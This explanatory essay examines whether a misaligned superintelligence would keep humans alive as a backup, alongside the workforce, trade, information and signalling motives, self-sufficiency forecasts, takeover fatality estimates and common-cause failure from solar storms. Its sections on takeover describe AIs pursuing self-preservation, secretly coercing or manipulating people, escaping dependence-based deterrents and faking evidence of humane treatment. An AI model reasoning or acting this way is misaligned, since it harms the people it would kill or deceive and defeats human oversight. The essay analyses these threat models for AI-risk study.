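# Whether a superintelligent AI would keep humanity alive as a backup

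## The argument and where it comes from

People debating AI risk occasionally argue that a superintelligent AI with no regard for human welfare would still have a reason to keep some people alive. If the AI failed and could not restart itself, the survivors could rebuild it or build something like it.

The backup argument answers a fear about superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms humans at essentially every cognitive task. The idea of such a machine predates the term "superintelligence". In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity* and treats the arrival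 of superhuman minds as the essence of what he calls the singularity.

The fear is that such a system will be misaligned, meaning that its goals will differ from those its makers intended and give no weight to human welfare. It could be dangerous without hating anyone. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known line that people are made of atoms which the AI could use for something else. It also reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If Bostrom is right, getting smarter would not by itself make an AI kinder.

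A superintelligent AI might find people useful even if it did not value them for themselves. Philosophers call this instrumental value, the worth a thing has as a means to some other goal. Writers on AI risk often picture the AI as an optimiser, a system that picks, from the options it can find, the one that best serves its goal. Their stock example is an optimiser whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has a reason to avoid breaking, even if nobody programmed a survival instinct into it, because it cannot make paperclips if it is broken.

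Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the general case. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise it, standard microeconomic theory prescribes certain behaviours that help with almost any set of goals. Extra resources help, and so does staying in existence, because an agent that survives is more likely to further its goals. Others can exploit an agent that breaks the axioms of rational choice, so an AI that understood this would tend to modify itself to fit them more closely. This theory describes a type of agent, and Sotala and Yampolskiy allow that the right design might partly work around these tendencies. But the backup argument concerns that same type of agent, with a long-term goal and the competence to protect it.

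On this account, the AI values its survival only as a means to its goal. If the paperclip maker disappears and a successor with the same goal takes over, paperclips still get made, and by the AI's own standard little has gone wrong. The AI would protect its hardware and spread copies of itself for the sake of that goal, so it also has a reason to care about what happens after every copy is lost. The argument for keeping humans alive as a backup starts from that concern.

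### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. **The AI's own precautions leave some chance of failure.** It might keep copies of itself on every continent and still run them all on software with the same undiscovered bug.
2. **Some failures would spare people.** A solar storm that knocked out power grids might leave the people living under the power lines unhurt.
3. **Survivors could restore an AI.** Engineers, or their great-grandchildren, might get chip factories going again and train a new system.
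4. **It would share the old AI's goals.** If the first AI wanted paperclips, a second one devoted to human happiness would be no use to it.
5. **People add something to the AI's other backups.** A vault on the Moon, with robots and a copy of the software inside, might do the same job. People add something only if there are disasters in which the vault fails and they don't.
6. **The gain exceeds the cost and danger of keeping them.** People need land and food, and they might one day switch the AI off or build a rival to it.

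The argument depends on all of these premises. Someone can accept that an AI might fail, that people might outlive it and that they would rebuild it, but still reject the conclusion because they think the rebuilt AI would have different goals.

Most of the premises are matters of degree, so they can be combined as probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the AI fails despite its precautions, *s* the chance that people outlive the failure, *r* the chance that they then build another AI, *g* the chance that this AI has the old goals, and *a* the chance that no other backup would have rescued the project anyway. Each chance after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The probability that people rescue the AI's project is then *p* × *s* × *r* × *g* × *a*. Nobody knows these numbers. With invented values of 1 in 100 for *p*, one half each for *s* and *r*, and 1 in 10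 each for *g* and *a*, the product is 1 in 40,000.

An optimiser with an enormous future at stake could still decide that a 1 in 40,000 chance easily justifies setting aside some farmland. Much of the argument's appeal comes from this reasoning, in which a small probability multiplied by enough paperclips outweighs almost any upkeep.

But the danger grows in the same way. Suppose that keeping people around carries a chance *d* that they ruin the project. The AI then stands to lose the same enormous future it stands to regain, so the size of that future drops out of the comparison. Ignoring upkeep, an AI that goes by expected value should keep people only if *p* × *s* × *r* × *g* × *a* is larger than *d*. In the invented example, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of successful sabotage would be too high.

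The backup argument matters once AI is self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Before then, an AI would have a much more obvious reason to spare people, since killing them would stop its power stations and chip factories. Older claims that machines will need us mostly concern this earlier stage.

### From machine breeders to a backup system

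One older claim dates from 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler argued that machines would need people to help them reproduce. His argument depends on machines needing human labour, so it no longer applies once machines can build machines.

The backup version of the argument is harder to date, because people have mostly made it in passing. In an online debate over whether humans or machines ought to inherit the future, one participant suggested that people might be useful "for a while" for rebooting the system after a major setback. The participant added that humans "have successfully booted things up once already" and that other backups would probably be less well tested. This is a sound engineering instinct, since a method that has worked once has a track record that an unopened vault of robots lacks. But humans have only shown that they can produce AI of some kind, and nobody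 has yet tried to produce one with the goals of a lost predecessor. "For a while" is also a significant limitation, since an AI with enough time could test its other backups too.

Vinge seems to have held a version of the view himself. In 2012, while drafting what became the survey, Sotala asked other writers for examples of the claim that AIs will need us. He had a heading for it but only two sources. He wanted arguments that an AI which destroyed humanity would lose something essentially irreplaceable, which is a stricter claim than the familiar point that AIs might gain by trading with people.

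One respondent, who had interviewed Vinge for a book on the singularity, passed on two of Vinge's reasons for machines to keep humans. The first compared life to tangled computer code, from which it is very hard to remove every dependency. This is similar to Butler's claim, except that the machines may not have noticed the dependencies. The second was the backup argument, that if all the machines went away, people would build up to a singularity again because it is in their nature, so "keeping us is a kind of backup system".

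The interviewer was probably James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College who published *Singularity Rising* in October 2012. The wording is the interviewer's summary of a conversation, so it would be unfair to hold Vinge to every word. As reported, Vinge was confident about premise 3, that people would build AI again, but said nothing about whose goals the second AI would have. This omission matters because the first AI would benefit only if the second shared its goals, which is much harder to promise than another singularity.

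In their published survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss the idea only briefly. They cover three reasons people give for doing nothing about AI risk: that AI is too distant to worry about, that it poses little risk, and that human extinction would not matter. Machines' need for people has no heading in that section. They discuss the most closely related argument, which concerns trade, under proposals for fitting AIs into human laws and markets. Some writers appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this assumes AIs would lack the will or the opportunity to get rid of people and replace them with a better trading partner.

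Sotala and Yampolskiy use the example of the British working horse, which they take from the economic historian Gregory Clark. The horse population peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, and by 1924, with internal combustion engines doing much of the work, it had fallen below two million. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it did not cover the cost of their feed. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that if humans had only negligible power, AIs "might not have any reason to keep us around".

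The horse analogy only partly answers the backup argument. A backup doesn't have to be useful every day, only in a catastrophe that may never come, so a farmer might sensibly keep one old horse in case the tractor broke down. The point about replacement applies much better. An AI that could replace people with a better trading partner could presumably replace them with a better backup too, but premise 5 is that it couldn't, or at least not completely.

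### Letters to a future AI

In the years after the survey, a small genre of open letters to AIs developed, appealing to their self-interest. Turchin (2017), in *Message to Any Future AI*, suggests around forty arguments. Most resemble Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of a very large benefit justifies a minor precaution. Turchin's central claim is that living people would be more valuable to an AI than their atoms, for instance as workers or as inhabitants of historical simulations.

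Yampolskiy had written with Sotala that AIs might have no reason to keep people around, but he later helped write a list of possible reasons. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) open *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* by suggesting that an AI that spares humanity gives itself time to discover a use for it. If the AI is determined to kill everyone, they ask it at least to make sure first that it could bring people back. Chakrabarti (2025) revised and extended the letter in *Epistle to the Successor* and tried to make the case less human-centred.

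Miller and Turchin, in *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, come closer to the backup argument. They argue that even a superintelligence may have blind spots, and that a mind built differently is well placed to notice them. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any human. Researchers found that it would blunder when they added one or two meaningless stones to the board. Defending premise 5 requires a point like this, because people are useful as a backup only if they don't share the AI's weaknesses. But Miller and Turchin have people inspecting a working AI, which is easier than reviving a dead one, since a person can find a flaw in a Go program without being able to build the program.

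In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, the economist Miller writes that humanity's best chance depends on even unaligned AIs seeing some practical benefit in preserving people. His cautious guess is that humanity's overall odds of survival are between 10 and 40 percent, but he does not say how much of that, if any, rests on people's value as a backup.

Elon Musk is probably the most famous person to have said something close to this idea. At the Milken Institute's Global Conference in May 2024, he predicted that biological intelligence would eventually make up less than 1 percent of all intelligence, and added that it could serve "as a backstop, as a buffer of intelligence". He did not say that an AI would choose to keep it for that purpose, so his remark supports at most the first half of the argument, that biological intelligence could serve as a backup.

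### The caretaker essay

The fullest statement of the argument is an essay that a pseudonymous writer, A. Nobody, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. A. Nobody had argued in earlier essays that artificial general intelligence would probably wipe humanity out, and in this one looks for an exception. The essay is about a superintelligence that optimises solely for a single task, and the author sees only one realistic way for people to survive it, which is as caretakers of its machinery.

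According to A. Nobody, human caretakers would have three advantages. The most important is robustness in a disaster. A severe solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse or a global malfunction might overcome the shielding, backup systems and self-repairing robots all at once. People, who are good at improvising in unforeseen situations, could then step in. This is a direct argument for premises 1 and 2, but the author doesn't estimate how likely any of these threats is to disable machines and spare people.

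Mutual dependence is another supposed advantage. If the AI is people's only source of comfort, security and essential goods, they will want to keep it running for their own sake. In A. Nobody's view, this would be more stable than coercion. That may be right, but it only makes people less dangerous to keep, which bears on premise 6. It gives the AI no reason to keep them, since without people there would be no risk of rebellion.

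The remaining claim is that people are efficient because they heal, learn from experience, and can handle a wrecked power station that a rigid automated system could not. The comparison is fair for present-day robots but odd for a superintelligence, which is by definition better at cognitive tasks such as general judgement and improvisation. People might still have a physical advantage, because human bodies repair and feed themselves without a supply of spare parts.

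These caretakers repair a damaged AI, whereas the survivors in Vinge's remark start again after all the machines have gone. Repair makes premise 4 much easier to satisfy, because the old software, if intact, still contains the old goals. But it works for fewer disasters, because something must be left to repair, and in many of those disasters the AI's own spare robots might have survived too.

A. Nobody then concedes that the AI doesn't truly need humans and could almost certainly design systems to do everything on the list, in many cases better. Humans would be an extra layer of redundancy on top of those systems. Even a small, closely managed population might revolt, and a ruthless optimiser might refuse to accept any such risk. A. Nobody concludes that the outcome is possible and worth thinking about, but unlikely and a bad thing to bet on.

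## How a backup differs from other reasons to keep people alive

An AI might keep people alive for reasons other than backup. It might need workers, want trading partners, hope to learn something from people, or want to show somebody else that it had treated humans well. Discussions of whether AI will need us often mix these reasons with backup, which makes the backup argument look stronger than it is because readers count evidence for the other reasons towards it.

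People kept as a backup are useful to an AI only once it has stopped, whereas workers and trading partners are useful while it is running. If everybody vanished when no disaster was under way, an AI that needed workers would soon be in trouble, but one that kept people purely as a backup would carry on as before, with slightly less protection against a future disaster.

The timing also affects whether the AI could use a scan instead of a person. A scan is a digital copy of a brain detailed enough for a computer to run as a working mind. Nobody can make one today, but writers on superintelligence often assume that a superintelligence could. A scan doesn't eat and takes up very little room, so for many purposes the AI might prefer it to a person. But if a disaster had stopped every computer, no scan could run, and a few living engineers might still be useful.

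### People as a workforce

At present, the best reason for an AI to spare people is that it would stop working without them. Jeffrey Heninger makes this case in a post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, in response to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI takes over by killing everyone on Earth in the same second. Heninger points out that both sides can lose a conflict, and argues that an AI that did this in anything like today's economy would destroy itself too.

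The AI would need electricity, and people run the power plants and make the spare parts for them. It would also need new chips. Heninger puts the lifetime of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, at about five to seven years. Replacing one depends on a very complicated supply chain that is spread around the world, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the know-how is unwritten. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

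Heninger allows that a very capable AI might work all this out for itself, but says it couldn't be confident without trying, and an AI that killed everyone first would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tested. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still need training to do a skilled job.

The AI could practise first, but Heninger thinks people would probably notice. A chip factory or a private power grid is much harder to hide than an AI's goals. The AI could also try to persuade or enslave the people with the right skills until it had learned their jobs. Heninger thinks this is possible but difficult, because the AI would need all the relevant people across the world to cooperate and couldn't just pick a small group that was easy to persuade.

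Heninger also considers an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. His argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it can pursue only if it survives. An AI without such goals would have no special reason to avoid suicide, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources, and so less reason to kill everyone. Heninger doesn't rule out that it would do so anyway, since some human murderers kill themselves too.

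His point about detection seems the weakest. People would notice an AI running a chip factory, but they might well be pleased. Companies already want to automate their factories, and an AI could get a lot of practice by doing what its owners asked.

One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that Heninger hadn't tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems, and so had overstated them by missing "obvious partial mitigations". Commenters on the copy on the forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI), suggested several. The AI might find a much simpler way to manufacture its hardware, use implants to make a fraction of today's population keep working, or have enough automated industry to give it years to learn the rest. With no customers left, it could also run on some of its chips and keep the others as spares.

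These remedies are only partial. Spare chips would give the AI more time, but a power grid without staff could fail long before the chips did. Forced labour would be grim, but it would leave some people alive.

Another reply was that any AI able to kill everyone at once would have foreseen the problem and secured its independence first. That seems right, but it doesn't contradict Heninger, who was writing about an AI that kills everyone *before* making sure it can sustain itself. His argument gives the AI a reason to become self-sufficient first. One commenter doubted that people have any knowledge an AI couldn't recover, but still expected the easiest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some of them around, perhaps for generations. Even so, the AI would need those people only until it had replaced them.

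### When the AI stops needing workers

Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, has tried to specify when that would be. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasters and applies it to a whole population of AI systems together with their chips, power plants and robots.

Cotra's standard is demanding. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she explains that the machines would have to repair everything they ran on. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. She adds that they might have to guard against geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field that follow eruptions on the Sun. If so, an AI that met her standard would already have taken precautions against a disaster that advocates of the backup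 argument often cite.

An AI could have the skills to replace people and still depend on them. If people were still running the power plants, for example, it might not be able to build robots fast enough to take over after everyone died. Cotra doesn't expect a long gap between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it, because companies would race to automate as soon as they could. In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

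In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about how soon AI might become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, gives less than a 10 percent chance that self-sufficient AI arrives within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never arrives.

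Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads more slowly than people expect. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that bring people their lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough.

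Lee expects more trouble with humanoid robots. Human hands have many touch sensors and can make very precise movements, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot might go back to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor. He thinks that once somebody had a prototype that matched the human body, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired copies.

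Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. The robots aren't very useful yet, but she suspects their software limits them more than their bodies do, and she expects AI to get much better at controlling them. She also thinks advanced AI might skip humanoid robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but says it could take decades.

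Lee and Cotra also disagree about the unwritten know-how that Heninger describes. Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies would by then have trained AI systems to do those jobs, because it would be profitable. An AI might also learn an unfamiliar job as a person would, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

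Both forecasts are personal judgements, and settling the dispute would probably take better data. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole process of producing AI and record what people and robots do at each stage. In the meantime, she and Lee largely agree on watching how many humanoid robots companies make, how good the robots' hands are, and how much the robots cost to buy and repair.

### How many workers the AI would need

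The number of people the AI needs could fall a long way before it reaches zero. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that relied on about a thousand unskilled people, who wore cameras and earpieces so the AI could direct them. She later explained that millions of robots would do most of the work and people would handle the leftover tasks, as they do in highly automated factories today. She thought thousands of people might be enough.

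Lee thought the AI would need tens of millions of people, though he was unsure of the exact scale. A robot might do 99 percent of a job, but somebody would have to be there for the remaining 1 percent. The jobs are also spread out, so a thousand people living in one place couldn't do them all. If the AI needed something from a mine in Chile, it would need a person at that mine, and it would need others to climb telephone poles and get through crawl spaces to connect cables.

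Cotra also guesses that an AI would need tens of millions of people today, so they mostly disagree about how far that number will fall before robots can do everything. She cares about the number because it affects what kind of human support an AI would need for a takeover. If it needed tens of millions of people, it would need something like a functioning society on its side, but if it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, it could get by with willing defectors or people it had coerced.

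Cotra's guess of tens of millions of workers is around 1 percent of the world's population or less. Those workers would need farmers and doctors, and Cotra doesn't say whether her guess includes them. Even if they were added, an AI that badly needed human labour could have no use for most of the people now alive.

In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra breaks the end of human labour into stages. At the first, "adequacy", machines can just about keep an industry going by themselves, but removing the people would be disastrous for output. At "parity", losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person who teams up with a strong chess program can do no better than defer to it on every move.

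Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from power plants to chip factories. She expects research to reach adequacy within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AIs would learn physical skills quickly, so automating production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

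The workforce argument therefore weakens by degrees. Once AI production reaches adequacy, the AI could survive killing everyone, but it would still lose a great deal of output. At supremacy, killing everyone wouldn't reduce its output, and people's work is worth less than the food they eat. The backup argument then has to justify keeping people alive without help from the workforce argument, because only a failure of the machines could make people useful again.

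Cotra's description of supremacy weakens the case for keeping people as a backup. She thinks people would be worse than useless for any physical goal whose success an outside observer could check, such as restarting a dead power station. If she is right, people would be useful in a disaster only if it had also destroyed every machine that could do the job.

Workers and backups are easy to confuse because one person can be both. An engineer who keeps a power station running could also restart it after a failure. While the AI needs her every day, keeping her as a backup requires nothing extra. Once it has automated her job, it has to decide whether the chance of a disaster is reason enough to keep feeding her.

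### Why dependence doesn't protect people for long

An AI that needed people could well delay a takeover, since it might lose its electricity if it tried and failed. But Cotra points out that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, not before they gained control. They could manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure they lacked, perhaps in secret, and keep firm control of the world while people went on doing essential physical work.

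The protection would also gradually weaken without any plotting by the AI, because companies have their own reasons to replace workers. If Lee is right that the AI might never become fully self-sufficient, it would keep needing people and the protection could last, but only for those whose work it needed.

One proposal is to deliberately prolong AI's dependence on people. It draws on the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Governments might delay handing critical infrastructure to AI, control the supply of chips and require data centres to depend on manual operation. An AI that killed everyone would then cause its own shutdown. Nobody would have to decide to retaliate, so there would be less room for the misjudgements that nearly caused nuclear wars.

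This might give people some time, but it would be hard to maintain, because any company or country that automated its data centres anyway would gain an advantage. The AI would only have to free enough data centres from human control to survive and expand. It could also threaten the operators, and then the deterrent would save only them. An AI that relied on such a system would also have a strong reason to escape from it, whereas the backup argument is meant to apply to an AI that has already escaped and still chooses to keep people alive.

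### People as trading partners

An AI that didn't need people might still gain by trading with them. This argument relies on comparative advantage, and Sotala and Yampolskiy criticise it with the example of the working horse. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either write 1,000 reports or inspect 100 bridges, while a person can write one report or inspect one bridge. The AI gives up ten reports for every bridge it inspects, while the person gives up only one. If the person inspects a bridge and the AI gives the person five reports in return, both gain.

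Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies this reasoning to radiologists. A radiologist can specialise in work that calls for judgement, because the computing power needed to replace her could be diagnosing thousands of other patients. But the article concedes that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about people that Clark made about horses, that their wage may not cover what they need to live, and in the example five reports might not be enough to buy lunch.

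Sotala and Yampolskiy also objected that an AI could replace people with a better trading partner. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares added in *But why would the AI kill us?* that it could build the replacement out of people's atoms, and that the replacement might be a machine that worked without payment. Trade therefore stops protecting people once the land and energy that keep them alive are worth more to the AI in some other use and nobody can stop the AI from taking them.

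For most intellectual work, a scan of a person would do as well as a living one, and the AI could run it for the cost of the electricity. Machines could do the physical work. A bridge inspector can be a good trading partner without knowing anything about AI, but people kept as a backup must be able to produce another AI. Soares gives that ability as a reason to get rid of them.

### People as a source of information

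An AI might also keep people in order to study them. Human history, biology and culture took a long time to develop, and an AI that destroyed them could lose data it couldn't get anywhere else. Turchin appeals partly to the value of such data when he suggests that people could help an AI run simulations of the past.

Of the reasons to keep people alive, their value as a source of information is the easiest to satisfy with a record. An AI could scan every brain, sequence every genome and copy every library, and then do what it liked with the originals. Living people would go on producing new information, but so would scans if the AI ran them. The AI might hesitate if it didn't yet know which questions it would want to ask, and the same point about option value applies to backup. Otherwise, it would have no further use for living people as a source of information once it had a good enough copy.

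The AI would presumably also want a copy of human technical knowledge for its backup plans, and that could weaken the case for keeping people. If robots can use the records to restart a factory, the AI doesn't need human engineers. But if only people can use the records, each makes the other more valuable as a backup.

### People as evidence of good conduct

An AI might also keep humanity alive to make a good impression on others. It might expect to meet alien civilisations, and the AIs they had built, as it spread through space. Those AIs might distrust a newcomer that had wiped out its creators, and might attack it or refuse to cooperate with it. Keeping humanity alive could show restraint without using many resources. The AI might reason similarly if it suspected that it was in a simulation, since its operators could be testing how it treated weaker beings. This reasoning could apply even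 if the aliens and simulators don't exist, as long as the AI thinks they might.

How much this moves the AI depends on its decision theory, meaning the rule by which it chooses between actions.

- **Causal decision theory** picks the action that will bring about the best results. An AI that followed it would spare people only if it expected this to have useful effects, for instance by preventing an alien attack. If it saw no such effect, it would have no reason to hold back.
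- **Evidential decision theory** picks the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The AI might spare people because merciful AIs seem likely to get on well with others. But it might equally decide that ruthless AIs are the ones that survive, and then killing people would be the good news.
- **Functional decision theory** treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may be running too. If AIs elsewhere reason in the same way, then by sparing its creators this AI in effect settles that they spare theirs. It therefore has a reason to do so if it would be better off among restrained AIs.

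The functional version gives the AI the strongest motive, but it depends on two demanding assumptions. Other AIs must reason similarly enough to this one, and how they treat their own creators must matter to this AI's goals. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would care whether a distant species survives only if AIs that spared their creators were also less likely to interfere with its paperclips.

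Aliens many light years away would also find it hard to check how people on Earth were really doing. The AI could force people to smile for the cameras, or kill them and invent the footage. If faking were easy, aliens would have no reason to trust the evidence, so the AI would have no reason to produce it. An AI that treated people well could invite inspectors and keep records that were hard to forge, but it would need a method that a dishonest superintelligence couldn't copy.

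AIs might be able to skip all this by examining each other's code to see whether they could be trusted. Keeping people alive would then be of little use as evidence. But letting a stranger examine its code would expose an AI's weaknesses, so it might still prefer to point to a thriving planet. The planet would have to be thriving because a superintelligence could maintain a token settlement with almost no effort, so an observer would learn very little about its character from one.

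Signalling gives an AI more reason to keep living people than trade or information does, because a stored scan would be poor evidence of kindness. This motive has no natural end date, but it would disappear if the AI became confident that nobody was watching. An AI that wanted to look good would need people to be happy, but unlike an AI that wanted a backup, it wouldn't need them to know how to build a computer.

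### What the estimates of survival rest on

Some researchers who expect an AI takeover to go badly still doubt that it would kill everyone, but for reasons other than the backup argument.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die in expectation, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction. Most of that 25 percent comes from a 15 percent chance that the AIs' industrial expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable. He adds about 5 percent for killing during the takeover and 4 percent for AIs that actively want people dead. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

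He is relatively optimistic because the AIs would give up very little by keeping people alive. He thinks it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, which would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so a very slight motive might be enough. He thinks the AIs might care about people a little for their own sake, or somebody else, such as aliens who care about species like ours, might offer them something in return for keeping people alive.

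This kind of trade differs from trade based on comparative advantage because the people in it have nothing to sell and are themselves what the aliens are buying. Soares accepts that an AI might save copies of human brains and sell them to aliens, but he counts most versions of this as death. Greenblatt counts people as survivors if they agree to become digital copies, or would agree on reflection, and he thinks preserving only copies might take as little as a trillionth of the AIs' resources.

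Commenters on Soares's post made similar arguments. The AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at more like 50 percent than 99, and argued that even a slight preference for human survival could outweigh the small disadvantage of keeping people alive. Another commenter, apparently Greenblatt, first put the chance that the AI kills more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, then later lowered it to about 20 percent. He cited trade and the possibility that AIs would be slightly nice, but said it would be "totally insane" to depend on either.

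One critic of Greenblatt's estimates argued that people would fight back once they saw what was happening, so the AI would either lose early or feel compelled to exterminate them. On this view, a successful takeover is unlikely to kill only about half of humanity, and the expected death toll after one is nearer 89 percent.

None of these estimates includes people's value as a backup. Greenblatt says that if all-powerful AIs didn't care about people and had no outside incentive to keep them, everyone would die. The backup argument is about exactly that kind of AI. If the argument works, he has overlooked a third motive, and judging by his figures for the delay and resources needed to keep people alive, it wouldn't have to be a strong one. But those figures don't include the chance that the people it kept would themselves cause an emergency.

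## Whether people would outlast the machines in a solar storm or a loss of power

The backup argument needs a disaster that stops every machine capable of restarting the AI but leaves people alive to restart it. A. Nobody suggests severe solar flares and electromagnetic pulses as candidates. Both are real hazards that can damage machinery without directly hurting anyone on the ground. It is much less clear that either could stop all the machines, or that people would cope better than the machines once the power was off.

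### Why spare copies can fail together

An AI that wanted to survive would probably start by making copies of itself. Suppose it runs two data centres, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Each additional data centre would make a total loss another hundred times less likely, and the AI would soon not need people or any other backup.

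But real failures are often connected. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both a system and its backup. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with control systems in nuclear power plants, divides such a failure into a cause and a coupling factor, which lets the cause affect several components at once. If a flood disables two pumps in the same basement, the flood is the cause and their shared location is the coupling factor.

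Engineers often measure the problem with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from shared causes and take out the whole group. If beta is one tenth, each data centre's 0.01 chance of failure consists of 0.001 from shared causes and 0.009 from its own. The chance of losing both is then

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

This is roughly eleven times the figure for independent failures, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes. A third data centre of the same kind would barely help, because the 0.001 probability of a shared failure would remain.

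*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical beta factors of about 1 to 10 percent for well-designed equipment, and higher ones for components that share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Copies of one AI running on one kind of chip would have a lot in common. The AI might also struggle to estimate its own beta factor. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers usually know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how many of those failures are shared. A superintelligence could analyse its design far better than they can, but it would still have few very rare disasters to learn from. This is a good reason to accept premise 1, that some chance of failure would remain.

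The usual remedy is diverse redundancy, which means backing up a system with one of a different design. A nuclear plant, for example, might have one pump that runs on electricity and another that runs on steam. People are about as different from a data centre as a backup could be, and a defect in a chip would not make them ill. But according to *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), diversity reduces common-cause failures but never removes them completely. People and data centres are still on the same planet, and they currently use the same power grid.

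### What a solar storm does

The most damaging solar storms begin with a coronal mass ejection, an eruption that throws a huge cloud of charged gas off the Sun. If the cloud hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field creates an electric field in the ground. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026) gives a local peak of more than 20 volts per kilometre as typical of an extreme storm in Britain. That is only a fiftieth of a volt per metre, but it could add up to 2,000 volts along a 100-kilometre power line.

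The voltage drives a current along the line, down to earth through the transformers at each end, and back through the ground. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) explains why transformers work poorly with this current. Grid current reverses 100 or 120 times a second, whereas the storm current is almost constant. It pushes the magnetism in the transformer's iron core to one side, until the core saturates during half of every cycle. The transformer then puts extra demands on the grid and distorts its current, and stray magnetism heats parts of the transformer that should stay cool.

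The extra demand can cause a blackout by making the grid's voltage collapse or by tripping safety systems that disconnect parts of the network. In March 1989 a storm brought down Quebec's grid in about ninety seconds and left over six million people without power for about nine hours. A blackout like that ends fairly quickly because most of the equipment still works.

Heat can do more lasting damage by burning a transformer's insulation. Hapgood and colleagues say a replacement takes one or two months if there is a spare elsewhere in Britain, and much longer if somebody has to order a new one. In 2014 the US Department of Energy put the wait at 5 to 16 months, or more when demand was high. The ruined transformers matter more to the backup argument than the tripped switches, because an AI could get through a nine-hour outage on batteries and generators.

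Fast particles from the Sun also age satellites' electronics and solar panels, and a single particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory. Electrons can build up inside insulating parts until they discharge in a spark. The storm heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites in lower orbits. During the storms of October 2003, American forecasters estimated that the International Space Station would lose 200 metres of height in a day, compared with 45 metres on a quiet day that month.

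### How bad the Sun can get

The largest solar storm on record is the Carrington event of September 1859. It disrupted telegraph networks around the world, and some telegraph machines reportedly shocked their operators and started small fires. Scientists compare such storms using the Dst index, which measures how far the magnetic field near the equator falls, in nanotesla. Recent estimates for 1859 are between −850 and −1,050. A 1989 storm reached −589, so by this measure the Carrington event was about 1.4 to 1.8 times as strong. Hapgood and colleagues cite estimates of a 3 to 12 percent chance per decade of another storm the size of the Carrington event.

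A storm of comparable size missed the Earth in July 2012. The storm of May 2024 hit, and reached −406, the largest value since 2001, according to *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025). It interrupted satellite operations and satellite navigation, and *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids* (French, 2026) puts the resulting loss to American agriculture at $500 million. However, the storm did not damage the British grid.

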